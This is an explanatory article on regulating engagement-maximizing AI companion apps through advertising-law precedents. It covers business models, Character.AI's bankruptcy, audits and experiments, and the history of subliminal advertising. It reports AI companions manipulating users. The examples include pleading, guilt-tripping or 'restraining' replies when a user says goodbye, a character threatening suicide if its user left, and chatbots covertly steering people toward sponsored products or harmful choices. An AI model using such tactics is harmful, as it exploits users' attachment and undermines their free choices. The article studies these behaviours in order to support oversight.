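# Regulating engagement-maximizing AI companions with precedents from advertising law

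## AI companions, their business models and the legal terms used here

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing, human-like personal relationship with its user. People treat these chatbots as friends, romantic partners, confidants or characters in a shared story. Many of the companies that sell them earn more when people use them longer and more intensely, so they have a reason to make the chatbots hard to stop using. Advertising law is a natural model for regulation because its regulators have already dealt with hidden persuasion, well-loved characters who sell things to children, and audiences who cannot tell a sales pitch from the rest of the show. How far those precedents apply depends on what a companion is and how its seller makes money.

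A user asks a task assistant a question, gets an answer and leaves. A companion also uses a large language model to generate text, but adds three layers around it. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), a guide from the advertising trade site PPC Land, describes these layers. The first is a persona, a written description of a character with a name, a past and a way of talking. The second is a memory store, which keeps facts from earlier conversations so that a reply on Friday can refer to a job interview the user mentioned on Monday. The third is a set of human-like cues, such as typing indicators, an occasional "um" and pauses that imitate someone writing a message. The cues don't improve the answers, as Rijo points out, but they make it easier to mistake the output for a person's.

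Companions also start conversations. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded scripted walk-throughs of five widely used companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Replika includes a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Linky sends many unsolicited messages, and its notifications do not clearly distinguish AI characters from the app's human users.

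The line between AI companions and ordinary assistants is blurry because many people use general chatbots for company, and state legislatures have drawn it in different places. People confided in chatbots as early as ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that turned users' own sentences back into questions. Microsoft launched Xiaoice, an "empathetic" social chatbot, in China in 2014, and Replika followed in 2017.

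### Where the money comes from

Subscriptions give companies the weakest financial reason to keep users talking for hours. Character.AI, the best-known companion platform, charged $9.99 a month for its paid tier, and a flat fee brings in the same amount from light and heavy users. Heavy users cost more to serve because computing costs rise with every conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). The company earns more when users renew, and those who feel attached presumably renew more readily, so a subscription business should care more about how long the relationship lasts than about minutes per day. This is an inference from the pricing, not a measured effect. Fewer than 5% of users across the category subscribe, according to figures from the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io that Rijo reports, so companies have to earn money from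 the rest in some other way.

Credits tie revenue to use much more closely. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined have an in-app currency, which users spend on items for the character or on more and better generated content, so each extra image or premium reply can be a sale. The currency also hides the real price, and a small leftover balance gives users a reason to come back. Several of the apps give out currency for logging in or trying a feature, apparently in the hope of a later purchase, so some of the extra use earns nothing immediately.

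Revenue from virtual gifts is less closely tied to time spent chatting. Replika's avatar expresses positive sentiments when the user buys something for it, and a deeply attached user who chats for twenty minutes a day may well spend more than one who chats idly all evening. Gift revenue probably depends on the intensity of the attachment. A rule that counted only minutes would overlook gift sales, which is one reason to define an engagement-maximizing product as one designed, trained or tuned to increase how long, how often *or* how intensely people use it.

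Advertising ties a companion app's revenue directly to users' attention, which ad formats measure in different ways. Every time a user opens a chat, HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen video ad, so its ad revenue should rise more with the number of visits than with their length. Other formats pay by time or by message. Advertising networks have also begun to place ads inside chatbot conversations, where users may find it harder to tell an ad from the companion's own messages.

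Data is valuable but hard to price. In the law review article *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, Browning (2026), a retired Texas appeals judge, describes a feedback loop in which developers need conversational data to make companions more engaging and human-like, so they build in features that prolong chats, such as probing questions, and longer chats yield more data. Companies can also share the data with third parties for targeted advertising. Most of the revenue from the data comes later and indirectly, through a better product or better-targeted ads.

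### How a company raises engagement

The most visible engagement tools are in the interface. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users currency the first time they open the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also give it to users who switch on notifications. All three use levels to track the "relationship" with a character, and reaching a new level unlocks features such as greater "intimacy". When a HiWaifu user closes a chat, a pop-up suggests similar characters. Game designers have used most of these devices for years, but companion apps attach them to a simulated person, so missing a day can feel like neglecting someone.

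A company can also change how its companions behave through the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, which users do not normally see. The model receives these instructions along with the persona, the stored memories and the user's latest message, and generates a reply that fits all of them. A company can change every character on the platform overnight, without altering the app's screens, by adding one line that tells the model to end each reply with a personal question or to show disappointment when the user wants to leave.

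A company can also train the companion's model itself, using a signal from users such as a thumbs-up, a star rating, or whether the person wrote back or returned the next day. It trains a second model to predict that signal from the text of a reply, then adjusts the companion's model so that its replies score higher on the prediction. A cruder method is to run several models on different groups of users and keep the one with the best retention. If clingy replies bring people back, both methods favour them without anyone having to write an instruction to be clingy, and the company may learn of it only by reading the conversations. A lawyer looking for evidence of manipulation may therefore find no document ordering it. This is a reason for those drafting rules to consider the target of the training as well as the content of the messages.

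The three routes are hard for outsiders to tell apart. Rauh and colleagues logged 171 instances of human-like presentation, and for 20 of them they could not determine how much came from the interface and how much from the model.

### Who uses companions

The usual figures for teenagers come from a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which Rauh and colleagues cite. Of those surveyed, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% were regular users, and 33% used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support, role-play or romance. The 33% figure is the most relevant to a rule about relationships.

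Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) put significant emotional or social use at 27% of online US adults. Far more people use chatbots of some kind, though polls disagree on how many. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, while a Pew Research Center survey covered in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) found that 49% use chatbots at all. A weekly figure should not exceed an overall one, so the surveys must differ in their questions or samples. Neither measures companionship, so citing them in support of a companion law would overstate how many people the law would affect.

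Rijo reports that the analytics firm Appfigures counted 337 companion apps with revenue in mid-2025, and that the top 10% took 89% of the revenue. Consumers spent $82 million on companion apps in the first half of that year. Deepsee.io examined 4,346 companion apps and found that 60% had a store rating that made them accessible to minors.

### The rise and sale of Character.AI

Two former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened its service to the public the following year. Users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023 after a $150 million funding round. In August 2024 Google paid roughly $2.7 billion in a licensing deal and rehired the founders.

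Families sued over the suicides of teenage users and other harm to children, and Character.AI and Google settled one such case in Florida in January 2026. Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, a change that Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, dates to 2025.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the accounts that its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court. In August 2026 the company took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Adams put the number of monthly users at about 12 million (other sources give 20 million or more) and average use at about 120 minutes a day.

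These figures suggest that heavy engagement is not necessarily profitable. Revenue came to about 44 cents per monthly user. Computing took 45% of costs, which implies a computing bill of around $6 million a month. That is more than the company's entire revenue, even though people spent two hours a day on the product. Advertising revenue did grow fivefold in 13 months, but the company had only just launched in-app ads at the start of that period and improved its terms with an ad provider in March 2026, so the growth is weak evidence that longer sessions brought in more revenue. It does show a company with mostly non-paying users turning to advertising when cash ran short.

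The first bid for Character.AI, $10 million in cash, came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Forty-two attorneys general objected because the assets included the conversations of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, chiefly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and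 adult users' data will move with it, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is set for December 7 and 8.

### The legal terms

**Section 5** of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Its wording is general and names no technology, so it can cover both a cereal advertisement and a chatbot. The FTC enforces it, either before its own administrative judges or in federal court. Private persons cannot sue under it, but state attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer-protection statutes, many of which have similar wording.

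Under Section 5, **deception** is a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably. "Material" means likely to affect what the consumer chooses to do. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips, a law lecturer, describes asking several companions in November 2026 whether they were human. A character on the app Nastia replied that it was "fully flesh and blood", while the chatbot Pi answered that it was an AI. The Nastia reply is false, but whether it is legally deceptive depends on what a reasonable user of that app would believe and whether that belief would change what the user does.

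**Unfairness** means substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, whether or not anyone was deceived. When Rauh and colleagues told a Nomi character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, it replied in part, "Wait, please don't go!" Those words contain no false claim about the product, so a regulator who objected to them would have to show injury and explain why the user could not simply close the app.

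**Commercial speech** is speech that mainly proposes a transaction. US courts protect it less than other speech, and do not protect it at all if it is misleading. A companion proposes a transaction when it offers the user a photograph for fifty credits, but not, at least on its face, when it asks about the user's day, even if the company trained it to ask because the question keeps people in the app. Much of what troubles critics of companions is this kind of conversation, while the advertising precedents mostly concern speech that proposes a transaction.

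The **FTC** polices trade practices in most of the economy, including apps, while the **Federal Communications Commission (FCC)** licenses radio and television stations and can attach duties to the use of the public airwaves. The FCC introduced the restriction on host-selling, in which a programme's host or character promotes a product in or next to that programme. A companion company needs no broadcast licence, so a legislator can borrow the idea behind that restriction but cannot count on the FCC to apply it.

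### The choices open to a rule-maker

Scholars disagree on how to classify AI companions legally. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* surveys proposals to treat them as consumer products, online platforms, medical tools or something like a relationship. Advertising law focuses instead on companies' trade practices, and it offers several ways to regulate companions that a legislature can combine.

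A rule-maker can ban a technique outright, as regulators did with subliminal advertising. A similar ban for AI companions might forbid emotional pleas when a user says goodbye. Bans work best when the drafter can describe the technique precisely, but a model that learns from retention data may drift towards a variant that the description does not cover.

Another option, modeled on the host-selling rule, is to separate selling from the relationship. The company could sell credits, gifts and subscriptions, but the character could not. Replika would have to change its design because it shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens. The rule would not cover a companion that keeps the user talking but never mentions money.

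Alternatively, the law can protect a class of users, most obviously children. Intervention is easiest to justify for them, and Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors suggests that such a limit is workable. But the limit depends on knowing which users are children, and the store age ratings that Deepsee.io examined are self-declared by the apps.

The FTC or a state can already sue a company under the general deception and unfairness standards, without a new statute. Each case depends on its particular facts, is slow, and usually follows the harm. It binds only the defendant, although other companies read the settlements.

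Finally, a legislature can regulate engagement features directly, by restricting daily rewards, unprompted messages or the use of retention as a training target. This approach addresses the complaint about companions most closely, but it has the least support in advertising law, which has mostly governed what sellers say and when they say it. Some versions would also restrict conversation that proposes no transaction.

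## What evidence of manipulation a regulator can gather

Under any of these approaches, someone will have to prove what companions do and how it affects people. Outsiders can document the behaviour by using the apps, but proving its effect takes experiments, and there are fewer of those. The evidence is strongest on how companions respond when a user tries to leave.

### Replies to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examines whether people say goodbye to chatbots. The researchers searched conversation logs for 60 farewell expressions and found at least one in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% on Flourish, a wellness companion. The share exceeded half in the longest conversations. An app can therefore use a goodbye as a signal that the user is about to leave.

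The researchers then audited six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies per app, and two coders checked each for manipulation. Only the companions' replies were real, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells". A lawyer who cites the study should disclose this before the defendant raises it.

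The coders found manipulation in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, an app run by a public benefit corporation. The widely quoted 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but one app is not enough evidence to credit its corporate mission.

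Most conversations contain no goodbye, so the manipulative tactics affect fewer than 37% of conversations. If users of the five apps say goodbye as often as users of Cleverbot and Flourish do, the tactics would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

### Whether the tactics work

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment, then told them to send a farewell. Each participant received a randomly chosen reply, either a neutral one or one of five manipulative ones from the audit, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

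| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes grabbing the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
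| Emotional pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | not tested | not tested |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The quitting experiment used a plainer neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now.")

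All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's headline claim of a fourteenfold increase refers to the number of messages, which averaged 0.23 after the neutral reply and 3.60 after the fear-of-missing-out reply. That tactic kept people about 80 seconds longer.

Questionnaires suggested that participants stayed out of curiosity after the fear-of-missing-out reply, and that anger was one reason they wrote more after each of the five replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot as they left. A company that cites longer sessions as proof of customer satisfaction would have to explain these results.

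In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. So an investigator can detect this tactic and measure its effect without building a long relationship with the companion.

A defendant would quickly point out that the researchers told participants in the experiments when to say goodbye, so nobody knows how many wanted to leave. Paid participants may also have thought "one more thing" was part of the task.

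Restraint and emotional neglect made people more likely to say they would quit, criticise the app to others and hold the company liable. Fear of missing out had no significant effect on any of these, even though participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. It was also the tactic that held people longest. Because people are unlikely to complain about it, a regulator who relies on complaints will mostly hear about cruder tactics. These results do not show whether any of the tactics is unlawful.

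### Whole apps and long relationships

A farewell test covers only the moment when a user says goodbye, but Rauh and colleagues followed each of their five apps from sign-up through free use to a paid subscription and its cancellation. They also reopened each app after 4 and 25 hours away. They looked for dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. The tests ran on factory-reset phones in November 2025, and two researchers annotated each app independently.

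The annotators recorded 276 dark patterns. Of these, 87 involved information that was unclear, missing, late, false or misleading, such as claims that a character had "infinite" memory. Another 100 involved the way an app presented choices, and over half of those were lopsided, like a large subscribe button beside a tiny "X". The remaining 89 fit no existing category, and the annotators disagreed about 12% of them, twice the average rate. One disagreement was over whether a character's thanks for a purchase counted as a dark pattern, which a court would probably find hard to decide too. The totals are a poor way to rank apps, since an app with more screens offers more to annotate.

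The Nomi character that begged the tester not to go was not unusual, since most of the characters expressed sadness at the news or asked for an explanation. Linky's character replied, "Why would you do that?" These replies support the farewell audit, but one message per app is too few to estimate how often characters respond this way.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. The relationships had lasted months or years, and 13 of the participants also shared excerpts from their chat logs. Participants described companions that ended every turn with a question, asked repeatedly for proof of love, and steered conversations towards sex against the user's wishes. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When another tried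 to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, the character replied that it would kill itself if she left.

That last case also shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. Another user had created the character, basing it on a figure from a novel who had a mental illness. The company may never have written or wanted such a threat, though it ran the model that produced it. The study's sample is small, the researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their AI relationships online, and several participants were dating general assistants such as ChatGPT. The study shows what can happen over a long relationship and gives investigators behaviours to look for, but it does not measure how common they are.

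Tests with simulated users fall between short tests and interviews. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes an audit in which simulated people with different personalities talked with paid Replika accounts, including in set scenarios of up to 15 turns. Replika expressed curiosity more often than any other emotion, and this appeared to draw more out of the user and keep the conversation going. An agency could run thousands of these conversations to learn how a companion behaves without exposing anyone to harm, but it would not learn how a real person would react.

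### Advertising inside the conversation

Most research on selling through chatbots has used general assistants, but it is becoming more relevant to companions as they start to carry advertising. OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, as *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes, and the pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

People often fail to recognise ads in a chatbot's answers. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *Ads that Talk Back*, describes a study in which 179 people tried a chatbot built to work products into its answers. About half of those shown a "Sponsored" link under replies containing ads did not notice it. In the groups that received ads, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. Participants rated answers with unlabelled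 ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. After the researchers told them about the ads, they called the practice manipulative.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a better label would have worked in that experiment, where the label was small and sat in a corner. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of participants picked one, close to chance. The figure was slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first. It rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade.

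Most of the effect came from the chatbot's persuasion rather than the chat window, and telling people about the sponsorship did not undo it. When Salvi and colleagues warned another group in advance and put a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% still chose one, a drop small enough to be chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent cut its success to 40.7%, but also made the promotion much harder to detect. Salvi and colleagues asked participants which books the chatbot had pushed. The share of named books that really were sponsored was 35% with labels, 18% without them and under 10% when the chatbot concealed its aim.

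Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, come closer to what companions do, because half of their scenarios concerned emotional problems. They gave 233 people hypothetical dilemmas and an AI adviser that was either neutral or secretly steering them towards a bad option, such as blaming themselves. In the emotional scenarios, participants moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the steering adviser and 12.8% with the neutral one. An adviser equipped with a list of established psychological tactics did no better, at 41.5%. A rule that banned a list of tactics might therefore miss an adviser that has only a hidden aim. Fewer than 10% of the people it steered in emotional scenarios mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive, though the researchers had not asked directly. (For the financial scenarios, the abstract and the results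 section give different figures, so the emotional results are safer to cite.)

A regulator can also test for sponsored steering without recruiting participants. *Just Ask for a Table* builds on earlier work in which most of 23 leading models, given instructions that gently nudged them, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The paper repeated the test with twelve models and found that a short request for a table prevented the steering. That may help someone comparing air fares, but a lonely user seems unlikely to ask a companion to put its suggestions in a table.

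None of these experiments used a companion that the participant already knew. Attachment might make a sales pitch more persuasive or make it feel like a betrayal.

### Whether companions do people good

A company accused of manipulation will point to its product's benefits, and some evidence will support it, but how much that evidence matters depends on what the companion is compared with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), which sets out hypotheses for others to test, defines harm as being worse off than without the companion, or worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. Most research on wellbeing compares having a companion with not having one, but a rule against a particular feature depends on the comparison with a more responsibly designed companion.

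*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), whose lead author also led the farewell study, reports the most favourable results. In a single session, talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The main reason seemed to be that users felt heard. In a second experiment, loneliness fell over a week, but it also fell in the comparison group, so the companion cannot account for the whole decline.

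Longer trials are less encouraging, but not alarming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, so lawmakers should be cautious about basing a law on the premise that companions are inherently addictive.

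*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which MIT and OpenAI researchers had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Loneliness fell very slightly, and so did time spent with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who used it longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The researchers did assign the type of chatbot, and after they adjusted for time spent, an emotionally engaging voice went with less dependence than plain text. Lawyers on both sides will probably quote this study.

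*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those whose intense use had persisted reported slightly lower wellbeing, mostly because they spent less time with others in person. However, nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out. The follow-up survey also measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so it can't rule out that people turned to the app after their social lives had shrunk for other reasons.

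Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on design in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted one language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and apparently invested in the user. They randomly assigned versions to 2,028 UK adults, who talked to them every weekday for four weeks. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Over the month, sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the warmer versions. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

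Only the design varied between versions, so this is the kind of comparison a regulator needs to support a rule on design features. The result also makes such a rule harder to draft, because attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking versions and was lower with the most intense ones. A ban on extreme behaviour could therefore miss the versions that produce the most attachment.

### What is missing

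The experiments on farewells, relationship-seeking design and chatbot advertising tested adults, while the demand for regulation is mostly about children. De Freitas and colleagues list adolescents among the open questions in their farewell study. Ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers assign a 14-year-old to a companion app that sends pleading messages when users try to leave. Investigators can instead set up test accounts registered with a teenager's age to see what an app would send a child, without involving one. They could also study what happened to teenagers after Character.AI ended their open-ended chats in 2025, if they can get data from before and after the change.

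No study cited here links a farewell tactic to lasting injury. Staying eighty seconds longer is a measurable change in behaviour, but it is not evidence of lost sleep or a damaged friendship. To test for such harm, researchers would need to follow the same users through months of repeated exposure.

Companies hold much of the most useful evidence. Their logs could show how many real users say goodbye, what reply they get, how long they stay and whether they then spend money. Records of product tests could show whether the company compared a clingy version with a plain one, and which it kept. System prompts and training targets would help show whether someone asked for the manipulative replies. Investigators with the power to demand documents should ask for these records, and for the users' ages where the company has them.

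### Running an audit

An agency does not have to wait for company data to measure how an app behaves. The farewell study and the walk-through of five apps suggest a workable procedure:

1. Write down what counts as manipulation, with borderline examples, before collecting anything.
2. Create fresh accounts on clean devices, so that earlier chats do not affect the replies. Record the date, app version, subscription tier and declared age.
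3. Choose characters at random from a defined list, such as the 500 most popular.
4. Hold a short scripted conversation, send a randomly chosen farewell and save the reply. In some of the tests, repeat the goodbye to see whether the companion persists, and log any notifications over the next day.
5. Remove the app's name and have two people code each reply independently. Report how often they disagreed.
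6. Run a smaller set of long conversations with simulated users, to catch behaviour that short tests miss.

Suppose 200 test farewells to one app produce 74 manipulative replies, or 37%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 ÷ 200) = 0.067,

or about 7 percentage points. The app's true rate under these test conditions is probably between 30% and 44%. That is precise enough to show that the behaviour is common.

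Comparing two apps takes more data, because both results are uncertain. In the farewell audit, Replika's rate was 31% and Character.AI's 26.5%, a difference of 4.5 points. With 200 replies each, the margin on that difference is

1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 200 + 0.265 × 0.735 ÷ 200) = 0.089,

or about 9 points. The audit therefore cannot show that Replika was worse. It can show that Talkie, at 57%, was worse than either.

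The sample a regulator needs grows quickly as the gap between two apps' rates narrows. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 95% confidence level, the regulator needs about 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² replies per app, where p₁ and p₂ are the apps' true rates.

| True rates of the two apps | Difference | Replies needed per app |
|---|---|---|
| 37% and 17% | 20 points | about 75 |
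| 37% and 27% | 10 points | about 340 |
| 37% and 32% | 5 points | about 1,420 |
| 31% and 26.5% | 4.5 points | about 1,590 |

When tests find no manipulative replies, the first formula gives a margin of zero, so the regulator needs a different calculation. A common rule of thumb estimates the upper limit on the true rate as 3 divided by the number of tests. Flourish had no manipulative replies in 200 tests, so its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

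These figures assume that the replies are independent, but replies from the same character tend to be alike. If an agency tests 20 characters ten times each and the correlation between replies from one character is 0.1, its 200 replies carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the margin of error on 37% grows from 7 percentage points to 9. Testing 200 characters once each avoids the problem. The agency should also repeat the audit a few weeks later, because the company may change its characters' behaviour as soon as it learns of the investigation.

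## Rules against subliminal advertising and other hidden techniques

An audit can establish what a companion does, but a regulator also needs a rule that forbids it. The oldest rules on hidden persuasion ban subliminal techniques, which try to influence people's behaviour with stimuli they don't consciously perceive. These rules followed a panic that began when a market researcher made a claim he could not support, and US regulators have punished almost no one under them. The European Union still started from the same idea when it banned manipulative AI, and that ban can apply to companions.

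### A cinema, a board game and a public notice

The market researcher James Vicary called a press conference on September 12, 1957. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he announced that he had spent six weeks that summer flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey. The slogans appeared every five seconds during the film *Picnic*, too briefly to read. The figures usually quoted, given in *Subliminal Perception and the First Amendment* (Silverglate, 1990), are a 57.7% rise in popcorn sales and an 18.1% rise in Coca-Cola sales among 45,699 patrons.

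Vicary never published the study, nobody has reproduced its result, and retellings disagree even on what the result was. *Eat Popcorn*, a 2022 article on the troubles of research into unconscious influence, puts the popcorn increase at 37%, while B&T, an advertising trade magazine, reports a larger increase for Coke than for popcorn. In 1962 Vicary told *Advertising Age* that his data were "too small to be meaningful", according to Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* Many later accounts say he confessed to a hoax, which goes further than those words.

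Subliminal advertising alarmed politicians long before anyone had properly tested whether it worked. In 1957 the trade magazine Broadcasting reported that congressmen feared someone would use it to plant a candidate's name in the public's subconscious. Two of them introduced bills in 1958 to penalise subliminal advertising on television, but these and another bill the next year died in committee. But from 1958 the National Association of Broadcasters' television code rejected messages below the threshold of normal awareness, and the networks refused to carry them. The code lapsed in 1983 after an antitrust suit over other parts of it.

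A few stations tried the technique, with poor results. WTWO in Bangor, Maine, flashed a request that viewers write to the station, and its president called the tests interesting but not yet very productive. The BBC broadcast a subliminal news item and asked viewers to identify it. Of the 430 people who replied, 150 thought they had seen something and 20 identified the item correctly, according to Schiller's *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law review note from the early 1980s.

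A television commercial for the board game Husker-Du prompted a formal US policy on subliminal advertising. Several stations aired it before Christmas 1973, with the words "GET IT" flashing on the screen. The company behind the game blamed "an exuberant but misguided young man" at the production house and withdrew the commercial, but the FCC and the FTC had already received complaints.

The FCC responded with a public notice on January 24, 1974. It called the use of subliminal perception "inconsistent with the obligations of a licensee" and said broadcasts that use it are "contrary to the public interest". It added that such broadcasts are intended to deceive, whether or not they work. The FCC could therefore condemn the technique without evidence that "GET IT" had sold any games and without settling the argument about Vicary.

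The notice is a policy on what broadcasters owe the public, and the FCC never turned it into a detailed rule. The entry in the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* (2025), only cites the notice and a 1977 information bulletin. The policy has force because a station must serve the public interest to keep its broadcast licence. Silverglate points out that the FCC can sanction only a broadcaster that knew about the message, and that it cannot act against the advertiser. That falls to the FTC, which would have to prove deception or unfairness.

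The US rule with the clearest definition covers alcohol advertising. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms prohibited any device that conveys a message through images or sounds "of a very brief nature" that people cannot perceive at a normal level of awareness. This wording fits Vicary's flashes, but not the dim words that Schiller describes, which advertisers could project continuously over an ordinary film. Schiller accepts many claims about the power of subliminal messages too readily, but the gap in the rule exists whether or not the messages work. A rule for AI companions that listed forbidden phrases could leave a similar gap.

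### Few complaints and fewer sanctions

In 1978 the FCC allowed an exception to its policy as an emergency measure, according to Time. Police in Wichita, Kansas, were looking for a serial murderer, and a local station inserted the message "Contact the chief" into a news report about the killings, but the murderer did not respond.

The one sanction usually mentioned is the FCC's admonishment of KMEZ-FM, a Dallas radio station, for carrying subliminal anti-smoking messages in 1987. An admonishment is a formal reprimand without a fine. Secondary accounts give little detail, so a lawyer should obtain the FCC's letter before citing the case.

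The best-known complaint concerned a Republican National Committee commercial from 2000 that attacked Al Gore's prescription drug plan. It showed the word "RATS", a fragment of "bureaucrats", for a thirtieth of a second. The letters were the largest in the commercial, according to PBS NewsHour's *Bush Defends "Rats" Ad* (2000). A Democrat in Seattle noticed the flash, and the Gore campaign publicised it after the commercial had run for about two weeks. Republicans said the effect was meant to make the commercial more visually interesting.

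Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and John Breaux, complained to the FCC, which wrote to 217 television stations asking whether they had aired the commercial and whether their executives had known about the word. The letter repeated the 1974 policy but made no finding (CBS News, *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt*). The FCC had no power over the party that paid for the advertisement. On March 9, 2001, its Enforcement Bureau dismissed the senators' request for an investigation (FCC, *Daily Digest*, 2001).

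There may have been so few sanctions because the ban worked. The networks had refused subliminal advertising since the late 1950s, and advertisers had little reason to risk a scandal for a technique with no proven benefit. But violations may also have gone undetected, since audiences do not complain about messages they never notice. The Husker-Du and "RATS" flashes became public because some viewers did notice them. We cannot tell from the record how much each explanation matters. A regulator that waited for complaints about companions would have the same difficulty telling compliance from undetected violations.

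### The British and European broadcasting bans

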